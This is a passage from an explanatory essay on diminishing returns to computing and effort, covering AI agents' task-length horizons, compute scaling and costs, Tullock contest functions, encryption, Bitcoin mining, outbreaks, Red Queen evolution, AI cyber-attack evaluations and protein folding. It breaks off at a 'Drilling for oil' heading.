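In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed applying the step calculation to METR's data, with human minutes in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the amount of a radioactive isotope does over time, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

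The model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent. That ratio is about a quarter, which is consistent with the predicted third within the margin of error. Ord judged by eye that the exponential curve fitted the data for six agents about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer adjustable parameter.

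A constant failure rate didn't fit the results for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4 percent chance at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they actually succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. (Ord's essay predicts 6.25 percent instead of 0.4, but that halves the success rate with each doubling of time instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

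Later work found that the constant rate doesn't fit agents very well either. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), where κ = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower κ means that the rate falls during the task. For the best models, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for people it was about 0.37. Ord then withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task.

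The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

| κ | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |

A lower κ improves an agent's odds on very long tasks but shortens the tasks it can complete reliably. The 99 percent column is an extrapolation, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure that horizon accurately.

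Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over them can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task, just as averaging over learners distorts a practice curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. When Zhao simulated data with a constant failure rate within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53.

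Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance on each task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

Repeated runs allow a better test of whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if rates vary between tasks. For five leading models in METR's original data, succeeding twice at the shorter task was more likely, which suggests that the failure rate rises over at least part of the task. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that human time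 may be only a loose measure of difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the length of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did when they found rising error rates in models that answered without reasoning.

Figures from real work show a similar pattern at lower success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's own data, says the company's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long, while a single constant failure rate would predict about 21 percent. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code to run models.

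These results imply a 50% time horizon of under four hours, compared with METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is also widening, because the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But employees choose which tasks to give the agents and may pick harder ones as the agents improve, so the agents' ability could be growing faster than these figures suggest. Still, METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it describes its tests as much cleaner than most paid work.

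### Horizons and computing power

An exponential trend over time doesn't show that returns are increasing, because the inputs have grown exponentially too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the horizons of OpenAI's models with the computing power OpenAI used for training and experiments between 2018 and 2025. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. As with Wright's law, two exponential trends imply a power law, here with an exponent close to 1, so each doubling of computing power came with roughly a doubling of the horizon.

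Better algorithms contributed to that. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with computing power for experiments in place of researchers. The horizon's growth rate is then γ × (growth rate of training computation + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency), where γ is the exponent on effective compute. They estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the horizon and training computation each grew 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months), γ is about 0.5. Ten times the training computation with the same algorithms would then make the horizon only about three times as long.

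Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation over about four orders of magnitude. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, though less so after an adjustment for models trained on too little text for their size. The horizons for Qwen were estimates based on other benchmarks. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line shows some sign of bending. The result is consistent with the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and a fixed gain on it corresponds to a fixed multiple of the horizon.

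If horizons follow computing power, they should grow more slowly when computing power does. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues predict that AI will succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay grows to seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

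This forecast assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. There is already some evidence against this assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Faster growth in computing for experiments could also speed up progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so the finding doesn't refute the model outright.

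### What an hour of work costs

Longer horizons may also depend on spending more to run the agents. Ord writes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that over the seven years of METR's trend, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. He divides the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task would take a person. If this hourly cost stays constant, agents remain as competitive with people on long tasks as on short ones.

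METR published a chart of horizon against cost for several models. For people, the cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, at about $120 an hour. As spending rises, each agent's horizon grows faster than its cost at first, then more slowly, and eventually hardly at all. The lowest cost per hour of task length was 40 cents for Grok 4 and $40 for o3. Hourly costs were much higher near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

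Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows when tasks become possible for agents, well before they become affordable. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord suspected that its estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. The cost of *matching* an older model has also been falling quickly, so a task that is at first too expensive for an agent may soon become affordable.

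### When the horizon becomes infinite

The 50% time horizon, like the mean time between failures, goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if the agent has become perfectly reliable at only one class of tasks.

Suppose 99 of every 100 steps in a task are routine, with a 1 percent chance of error, and the other requires judgement, with a 10 percent chance of error. An agent would then have a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 63 steps. If its developers eliminated every routine error, that length would rise to about 660 steps, and it couldn't rise further until the agent's judgement improved. But on a test that contained only routine steps, the improved agent could complete a task of any length.

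METR's tasks are well specified and software can score them, so an agent might complete all of them and still fail at much of what people do at work. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An ordinary calculator program has an effectively infinite horizon on the adding task that Sinha and colleagues used.

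## Contests with an adaptive opponent

METR's tasks stay the same however hard an agent works on them. A rival company or an enemy army can answer extra effort with extra effort of its own, so the result depends on what both sides spend. Economists model this with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning. The best-known one is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. A side that spends x against a rival that spends y wins with probability

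p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

The odds of winning are (x/y)^m, so the log-odds are m × ln(x/y). This is the Bradley-Terry formula behind Elo ratings, with x^m as the player's strength. Researchers use versions of it to model patent races, lawsuits and, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), radio jamming.

With m = 1, a side wins half the time if it matches its rival's spending, 90 percent of the time if it spends nine times as much, and 99 percent of the time if it spends 99 times as much. If both sides double their spending, the odds stay the same. If the rival doubles its spending every year, a side must do the same to keep an even chance, and must quadruple its spending every year to double its odds every year.

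| Exponent m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | Spending needed for 90% | Spending needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 81 times the rival's | 9,801 times |
| 1 | 67% | 9 times | 99 times |
| 3 | 89% | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

The exponent m reflects how much luck affects the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that the contest becomes a pure lottery as m approaches zero, and that the bigger spender always wins as m approaches infinity.

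A fixed prize limits how far rivals will escalate their spending. When m = 1 and two identical rivals compete for a prize worth $100, each does best to spend $25. Beyond that, another dollar raises a side's expected winnings by less than a dollar. If the prize doubles, each side's spending doubles too.

### Ratios or differences

In Tullock's formula, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two sides' spending. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which they depend on the difference, with log-odds of k(x − y). If k = 0.04, a lead of 55 units gives a 90 percent chance of winning whether the rival spends 100 units or 1,000. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, the same chance would take 900 units against a rival spending 100, and 9,000 against one spending 1,000.

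Hirshleifer expected the ratio of the two sides' spending to matter on a uniform battlefield where both have full information. He thought the difference would matter more when losers can retreat to a refuge, information is poor and winners get tired. His difference-based formula allows surrender. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize at 400 spends about 66 units, and a rival that values it at 100 does best to spend nothing and accept a 7 percent share. Under Tullock's ratio-based formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to any opponent who spends anything, so surrender never makes sense.

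Hirshleifer cites data on combat in the Second World War suggesting that extra forces helped most when the two sides were nearly equal. His formula predicts this, but Tullock's comes close to predicting it when m is large, so the data don't settle which formula is right. Jia and colleagues also point out that Hirshleifer's formula becomes Tullock's if we count effort as the logarithm of spending, because a difference in effort is then a ratio of spending.

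Theory narrows the choice of formula only a little. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) proves that under two mild assumptions, one being that more effort always helps, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total "impact". Those assumptions don't determine how impact depends on spending. Jia and colleagues think Tullock's version is probably popular because it is mathematically convenient. The claim that near-certain victory takes 99 times the rival's spending therefore depends on evidence that the particular contest works this way.

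### Guessing a secret key

An encryption key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all.

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 80 bits | 20 minutes |
| 90 bits | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 40 years |
| 128 bits | 11 billion years |

Lengthening a key from 80 bits to 128 requires six more bytes of storage and slightly more computation from the defender. If the attacker's computers become a thousand times faster, the defender can cancel the gain by adding ten bits. Only the attacker's work grows exponentially with key length, so doubling both sides' effort greatly helps the defender, whereas in Tullock's contest it leaves the odds unchanged.

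An attacker's chance of guessing a given key rises in proportion to the number of keys tried, but the length of key the attacker can crack in a fixed time grows only with the logarithm of computing power.

Intelligence helps an attacker far more when it reduces or removes the need to guess. Someone who learned 64 bits of the 128-bit key, perhaps through a flaw in the software that generated it, could guess the rest in about a fiftieth of a second at the same speed. Someone who tricked an employee into revealing the key wouldn't need to guess.

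### Mining bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central authority. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to its public record by making guesses that each have the same tiny chance of success. A miner with n of the network's N units of computing power can expect n/N of the rewards, as Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018) explains. Mining is Tullock's contest with m = 1 and many players.

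The rules keep the rate of new blocks nearly constant. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that a block should arrive every ten minutes on average. If every miner doubled their computing power, blocks would arrive twice as fast for about a week, until the next adjustment restored the old pace.

A smaller version of this happened in November 2026. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), miners averaged about 10^21 guesses a second over 13 days and found 154.9 blocks a day, against a target of 144. On 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61 percent, to 145.09 trillion, so the same amount of computing earned 7.08 percent less in expected block subsidy. At that difficulty, a block takes about 6 × 10^23 guesses on average.

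Bitcoin's mining difficulty can also fall, as it did from a peak of 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion the following June (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak*, 2026). *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) assumes that miners join until their costs use up the expected rewards. Total spending on mining then rises and falls with the value of the rewards, and more efficient machines let miners make more guesses for the same money without producing more blocks.

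A thief who wants to rewrite a past Bitcoin payment has to build a longer chain of blocks than the honest miners. If the honest miners find the next block with probability p and the thief with a smaller probability q, the thief's chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)^z. BSV Blockchain's *Probability Analysis* quotes this formula from Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's inventor. A thief with 40 percent of the computing power has about a 9 percent chance from 6 blocks behind and a 0.03 percent chance from 20. With half or more of the computing power, the thief is certain to catch up eventually. *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* (Blake, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic model, in which the thief can also delay the spread of new blocks. It proves that honest miners keep adding blocks permanently if their rate, after those delays, exceeds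 the thief's.

So waiting for more blocks gives exponentially better protection against an attacker who controls a minority of the network, but no lasting protection against one who controls a majority. Budish argues that the network must spend enough to make buying a majority unprofitable. This spending has to rise in proportion to what a thief could gain, so to protect ten times as much money, the network must keep spending ten times as much. Ordinary security is cheaper at large scale because one police force can protect many banks, as long as criminals don't attack them all at once.

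### Opponents that multiply

A pathogen can spread exponentially without anyone's effort. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 active cases that double every three days, and health officials can isolate 100 cases a day. New cases appear at a continuous rate of about 23 percent of active cases per day (26 percent with compounding), so isolating 100 a day shrinks the outbreak only if there are fewer than about 430 cases. Officials therefore have about 16 days to start isolating cases, or about 19 days if they can isolate 200 a day.

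Each doubling of a fixed capacity extends the time available to act by one doubling time of the outbreak. Waiting until day 30, when there are about 10,000 cases, raises the capacity needed to stop the outbreak from about 2 isolations a day to nearly 2,400, so early action is worth exponentially more than late action. Near the threshold, a small difference in the number of cases determines whether the outbreak ends. An outbreak of 420 cases would shrink and disappear, while one of 440 would keep growing.

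Slowing the growth helps much more than adding capacity. If masks or closures lengthened the doubling time from three days to six, officials who could isolate 100 cases a day could keep up until day 39. Gaining those extra 22 days by adding capacity alone would take about 170 times as much capacity.

The response may also multiply, as immune cells do after they recognise an infection. A response that grows faster than the pathogen eventually overcomes any fixed head start, but it may do so too late. If the response doubles every two days and the pathogen every three, a response that starts a thousand times too small catches up in 60 days. By then the pathogen has grown a millionfold, which the patient might not survive.

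### The Red Queen

Living things also adapt to one another over much longer periods. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that a group of related species is as likely to die out after a long history as after a short one. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* calls this the law of constant extinction and applies it to groups in the same ecological context. If 10 percent of these groups disappeared every million years, 35 percent would remain after ten million years and 12 percent after twenty million. The survivors would form a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

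Van Valen's explanation was the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. According to the review *Running with the Red Queen*, the hypothesis is that when one species adapts, others adapt in response, so average relative fitness stays constant despite endless evolution. But a constant risk of extinction is only weak evidence for this, because random disasters that struck old and new groups equally would also make the risk constant.

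Experiments provide more direct evidence. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from successive layers of pond mud. The parasites infected water fleas from their own time better than water fleas from earlier layers, yet the parasites' overall ability to infect changed little over the years. Both sides seem to have kept adapting without either gaining a lasting advantage in infection.

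None of this shows that the sacrifice needed to keep up grows exponentially, or even that it grows. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* separates two patterns that biologists both call Red Queen dynamics. In an arms race, new and better variants repeatedly spread through the whole population. In fluctuating selection, parasites specialise in the most common type of host, so rare types do well until they become common themselves. The same types can then rise and fall indefinitely without either side giving up more than its ancestors did. To find out whether the sacrifice grows, biologists would have to measure how much energy or how many offspring each side gives up for each successive gain.

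### AI models in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI agents can get in simulated attacks on computer networks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two exercises, one with 32 steps and the other with 7. Progress rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens the agents could use. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no plateau over that range.

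Using a better model helped far more than using more tokens. Given 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the longer exercise, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8.

AISI found a similar pattern in a separate set of shorter tasks, where each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens. Spending that starts this low can grow exponentially for quite a while and still be affordable.

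The gains look larger when measured by task length. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80 percent time horizon on these tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. A sevenfold increase in length from twenty times the tokens would correspond to a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. The gains were strongest where agents could check their own work, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget.

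AISI says that its simulated networks lack some security features of real ones, which makes them easier targets. More importantly for this question, these exercises aren't really contests, because they measure extra effort against a fixed obstacle. A real defender could also spend more tokens, for instance on finding and repairing weaknesses before anyone attacks. Under Tullock's formula, doubling both budgets would leave each side's chance of winning unchanged, but if each repair permanently blocked many attacks, doubling both would favor the defender. To learn which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to vary both sides' budgets in the same exercise, since curves for attackers alone can't show it.

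### When a modest lead is enough

Suppose greater intelligence lets one side use its resources twice as effectively. If both sides have equal resources, the smarter side wins 67 percent of the time when m = 1 and 89 percent when m = 3, where luck matters less. But if it has only a tenth of its rival's resources, it wins 17 percent of the time when m = 1 and less than 1 percent when m = 3. Reducing the role of luck therefore helps the smarter side more when resources are equal, but makes it harder for that side to overcome a large shortage of money or soldiers.

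Repetition also reduces the role of luck. A side that wins 60 percent of independent rounds has a 98 percent chance of getting ten wins ahead before its opponent does. But the opponent may learn from its losses, so a trick that works in the first round may fail by the fifth. A lead lasts longer if the winner can use each gain to improve faster than the loser can copy it.

A modest lead probably matters most when it changes which side's work grows exponentially. A defender who understands encryption can add a few bytes to a key and defeat an attacker with a million times more computing power. An attacker who finds a flaw in the same system can ignore the key's length. In both cases, one good idea gives an advantage that the other side can't overcome with any budget it could raise, at least until it has the same idea.

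## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the eight cases side by side. The figures are rough averages over the range that researchers have measured.

| Case | Input | Output and its scale | Cost of one step | Shape of returns | Mechanism | Known way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Computing power | Strength, in Elo points | 10 times the computing for about 240 points (chess and Go) | Logarithmic in Elo, power law in odds | Branching game tree | Pruning, better judgement of positions |
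| Weather forecasting | Computing power | Range, in days | About 30 times the computing for one more day | Roughly logarithmic so far, probably bounded | Chaos | Better observations, up to a limit |
| Manufacturing | Units made | Cost, in halvings | 8.6 times the output for one halving | Power law in cost | Trial and error | Fewer links between parts |
| Research | Researchers | Technology, in doublings | 1.15 times the researchers for one doubling (chips), 20 times or more (soybeans) | Power law in technology level | Easiest problems go first | New fields |
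| Training AI models | Training computation | Test performance, in ECI points | 10 times the computation for 11 to 15 points | Logarithmic in ECI, power law in odds | Disputed (rarer skills or gaps between examples) | Better algorithms and data |
| Reasoning time | Computation per question | Percent correct | 100 times the computation to go from 20 to 80 percent (o1) | S-curve with a nearly logarithmic middle | Repeated attempts at problems of unequal difficulty | Reliable checks on partial solutions |
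| Agents' tasks | Training computation | 50% time horizon, in hours | About 4 times the computation for one doubling | Power law in hours | One error ruins the chain | Catching and repairing errors |
| Contests | Spending relative to a rival's | Odds of winning | 10 times the spending for 10 times the odds (if m = 1) | Power law in odds | The rival's response | Making only the rival's work grow exponentially |

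For games, manufacturing, research and training, output is measured on a logarithmic scale. If we measure odds, cost or technology level instead, returns follow a power law, as they do for task length and contests. Weather forecasting is the clearest exception, because its range is measured in days, which are not logarithmic, and each extra day still multiplies the computing needed.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) says that power laws are so common partly because two exponential relationships can combine into a power law. In chess, the odds of winning and the amount of computing both grow roughly exponentially with search depth, so the odds are a power of computing. McNerney and colleagues explain their factory cost curve the same way, with the number of successful changes in place of search depth. Each successful change cuts the cost by a similar percentage, but the time needed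 to find the next one grows exponentially.

### Lines of inquiry with unequal promise

Suppose a thinker can follow many lines of inquiry, each taking a day, and starts with the most promising. The first is worth 100 units, the second 10, the third 1, and so on. After three days the total is 111, and further thought will never raise it to 112, so returns are bounded.

Whether returns are logarithmic depends on how many lines there are at each level of promise. If there are ten lines worth 10 units each and a hundred worth 1 each, and the pattern continues, each level adds 100 units but takes ten times as long as the one before, so returns are logarithmic. If each level has twenty times as many lines as the last, returns follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. This model varies the value of equally difficult lines, whereas Cotton-Barratt's model of research varies the difficulty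 of equally valuable problems.

The thinker also has to know which lines are promising. A thinker who chose at random from a fixed list would get constant returns on average, because the good lines would be spread evenly through the work, but would still be behind a thinker with better judgement until the list ran out. Steeply diminishing returns can therefore be a sign that the thinker set priorities well.

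Sourbut, who proposed this mechanism in *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning?*, concedes that it largely assumes its conclusion. A steep fall in promise from one line of research to the next is what diminishing returns means. The model also fixes each line's promise in advance, but in real research a result in one area often makes another area worth exploring.

### Designs that combine many parts

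If a design has n components and ten options for each, there are 10^n possible designs. Each extra component multiplies the effort of trying them all by ten. If each component adds the same value, returns to search are logarithmic.

Sourbut notes that this requires each extra component to add roughly the same value, and a similar number of good designs at each size. The result depends mostly on the first assumption. If each extra component doubled the value instead, returns would follow a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Designs built in layers, as cells are built from proteins and proteins from smaller molecules, might gain little for several steps and then a great deal when a new layer starts to work.

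*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) derives the gains from a search model. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far. The table leaves out constants.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of K recipes grows as | Best recipe from N ingredients grows as |
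|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log(log K) | log N |
| Normal | √(log K) | √N |
| Exponential | log K | N |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | e^√N |
| Pareto (heavy tail) | K^(1/β) | 2^(N/β) |

Gains are proportional to the number of ingredients, N, only in the exponential row. Jones shows that if N grows exponentially, productivity does too, under either a normal or an exponential distribution. The model avoids logarithmic returns because it counts the effort of adding ingredients but not the effort of testing each recipe. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and a hundred make about 10^30. If each recipe needed its own test, returns to testing would be logarithmic again.

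According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof once objected that most combinations are surely like chicken ice cream. A cook who can reject chicken ice cream without making it can rule out every recipe that combines the two. Martin Weitzman similarly argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process potential ideas, rather than to generate them.

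Some evidence favours thin tails. With a heavy Pareto tail, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year would be enough for steady growth, because each improvement would be large. Improvements are small if the tail is thin, so steady growth needs a rising number of valuable ideas. Jones points out that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all become much more numerous, though patent counts are a poor measure of ideas.

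### Is the pattern an illusion?

People might choose scales on which progress looks like a straight line. Counting breakthroughs, for example, can produce logarithmic returns. If attempts are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the Kth attempt sets a record by beating all earlier ones is 1/K, whatever the distribution. The expected number of records in K attempts is then 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K, which grows roughly as the logarithm of K. A historian who counted records would find logarithmic returns even if each record beat the last by a wider margin.

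The data are also rarely good enough to determine the shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues fitted both a logarithm and a power law to the data from each of their five fields.

| Field | Variation explained by a logarithm | Variation explained by a power law | Exponent of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Go | 49% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 94% | 92% | 0.04 |
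| Oil drilling (BP) | 85% | 78% | 0.11 |
| Protein structure | 87% | 88% | 0.04 |

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the power law is fitted to the logarithm of the output. Still, neither curve fits clearly better across the five fields. With exponents this small, the two curves nearly coincide over the range of the data.

The choice of scale can't explain everything, though. Chess federations use Elo ratings to compare people, and forecasters report days and degrees because their users care about them. METR measures task length in hours, and on that scale progress over time looks exponential. Whatever the scale, a stronger chess program or a longer forecast still took many times more computing.

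The other deflationary explanation is that people who look for long, steady records will mostly find fields with logarithmic returns. Suppose computing grows tenfold every five years in two fields. In the first, output is proportional to computing, so it rises a thousandfold in fifteen years, and people may soon have all they need. In the second, returns are logarithmic, so output rises by the same amount every five years for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Fields with much worse returns won't have long records either, because people will have stopped buying computers for them.

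Computers do a lot of work with nearly proportional returns. A machine twice as fast can sort a list almost twice as long in the same time. Sorting doesn't appear in collections of diminishing returns, because it stopped being a bottleneck long ago. So the eight cases are a biased sample of the tasks intelligence can be applied to, and they probably make returns look worse than they are on average.

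But selection among historical trends can't explain the results of experiments that researchers ran all at once. Andy Jones trained his Hex networks with different amounts of computation, Stockfish's developers varied thinking time, and Brown and colleagues varied the number of attempts. Returns were roughly logarithmic in these experiments even though none of the inputs was growing from year to year.

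### Ways out

Pruning reduces the factor b by which the work grows with each extra step. A tenfold increase in computing allows 1/log₁₀ b more steps. That is one step if b is 10, ten if b is 1.26 (as in recent versions of Stockfish) and 47 if b is 1.05. Returns stay logarithmic as long as b is constant and above 1, but good enough pruning could make each tenfold increase add far more steps than it does today.

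Heavy tails help when value comes from multiplying many factors. A product that is somewhat better, somewhat cheaper and somewhat easier to sell may be worth several times as much as its rivals. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, and the best of K draws from it grows faster than any power of log K. As with repeated attempts by a model, the searcher still has to recognise the best candidate.

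Splitting a problem can help even more, as with the combination lock that clicks for each right digit. Even a partial split saves a lot. If twenty yes-or-no choices fall into four independent groups of five, and each group can be tested separately, 128 tests are enough instead of about a million.

It also matters where a designer removes links. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a part can improve through any change that affects it, so its long-run rate of improvement depends on the change that disturbs the fewest other parts. The slowest part, whose least disruptive change disturbs the most others, sets the product's long-run rate. In one simulated design, the slowest part could improve only through changes that affected four parts, while the next slowest needed changes to two. Removing links in that design would raise the product's long-run rate only if they were around the slowest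 part.

New data can replace a lot of thinking. If a million explanations are equally likely, an experiment with two equally likely outcomes rules out half of them, and twenty such experiments leave about one. Without data, a thinker may have no way to choose between them. But experiments can be slow and expensive, and designing ones that divide the possibilities so evenly takes thought.

Making the environment more predictable is sometimes easier than predicting it. A grower with a heated greenhouse doesn't need three weeks' warning of a frost. The cost of greenhouses rises with the area covered, whereas the precision needed for a forecast rises exponentially with its range. But many chaotic systems are hard to control, and people who live in them may object to the attempt.

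### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein has 10^300 possible configurations, far too many to try them all. Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a competition called CASP, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

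Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 6.7 more points. They reviewed about 200 papers but could work out the computing power used for only five systems. Two were versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein structures, and the researchers had to estimate the computing power used for the first version.

An appendix reports a better test, in which Rosetta@home, a project that borrows computing power from tens of thousands of machines, ran the same program for longer. In the regression table, each tenfold increase in computing added 0.3 points on the hardest proteins and 0.6 to 0.8 on easier ones. (The text gives 3 to 8 percent, which doesn't match the table.) At 0.3 points each, it would take about 33 such increases to gain ten points. Most of the 6.7 points therefore probably came from better methods, which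 the five systems adopted as they grew.

*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s until 2016, while difficult proteins remained intractable, and then large gains in 2018 and especially 2020. A straight line through that history would hide the acceleration after 2016, which is the most important part.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating the physics, which takes too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins. AlphaFold 2 compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one is often matched by a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together in the folded shape. The network learned from these patterns and from roughly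 100,000 structures already determined by experiment. It also predicted the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences, and its developers trained it again with the most confident of those predictions.

In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (less than the width of a carbon atom), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The database of known structures is public, so rival teams could have used it too. Data alone therefore can't explain the gap, much of which came from the design of the network.

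But the data had taken a great deal of work to produce. Jumper and colleagues say a single structure takes months to years of painstaking work. Even at six months each, 100,000 structures would take 50,000 years of work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) likewise describes AlphaFold as built on decades of such experiments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that those decades had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. It then used AlphaFold to predict structures for nearly all human proteins.

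Others could then repeat the achievement with fairly little computing hardware. *OpenProteinSet* reports that an open copy of AlphaFold 2, trained on 44 graphics processors, averaged 73.8 points on a later set of CASP proteins, compared with 74.6 for the original. But the original network generated part of the copy's training data.

Returns became slow again once the new method existed. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* advises users to put more effort into finding related sequences. When that fails, generating many more candidate structures gives the best chance of success but takes much more computing. The method is also less reliable on proteins unlike those it was trained on. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) attributes some of its successes with proteins that switch between two shapes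 to examples in its training data.

Language models made a similar jump in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to a new training method, not to much more training computation. With the new method, accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of computation.

### Drilling for oil

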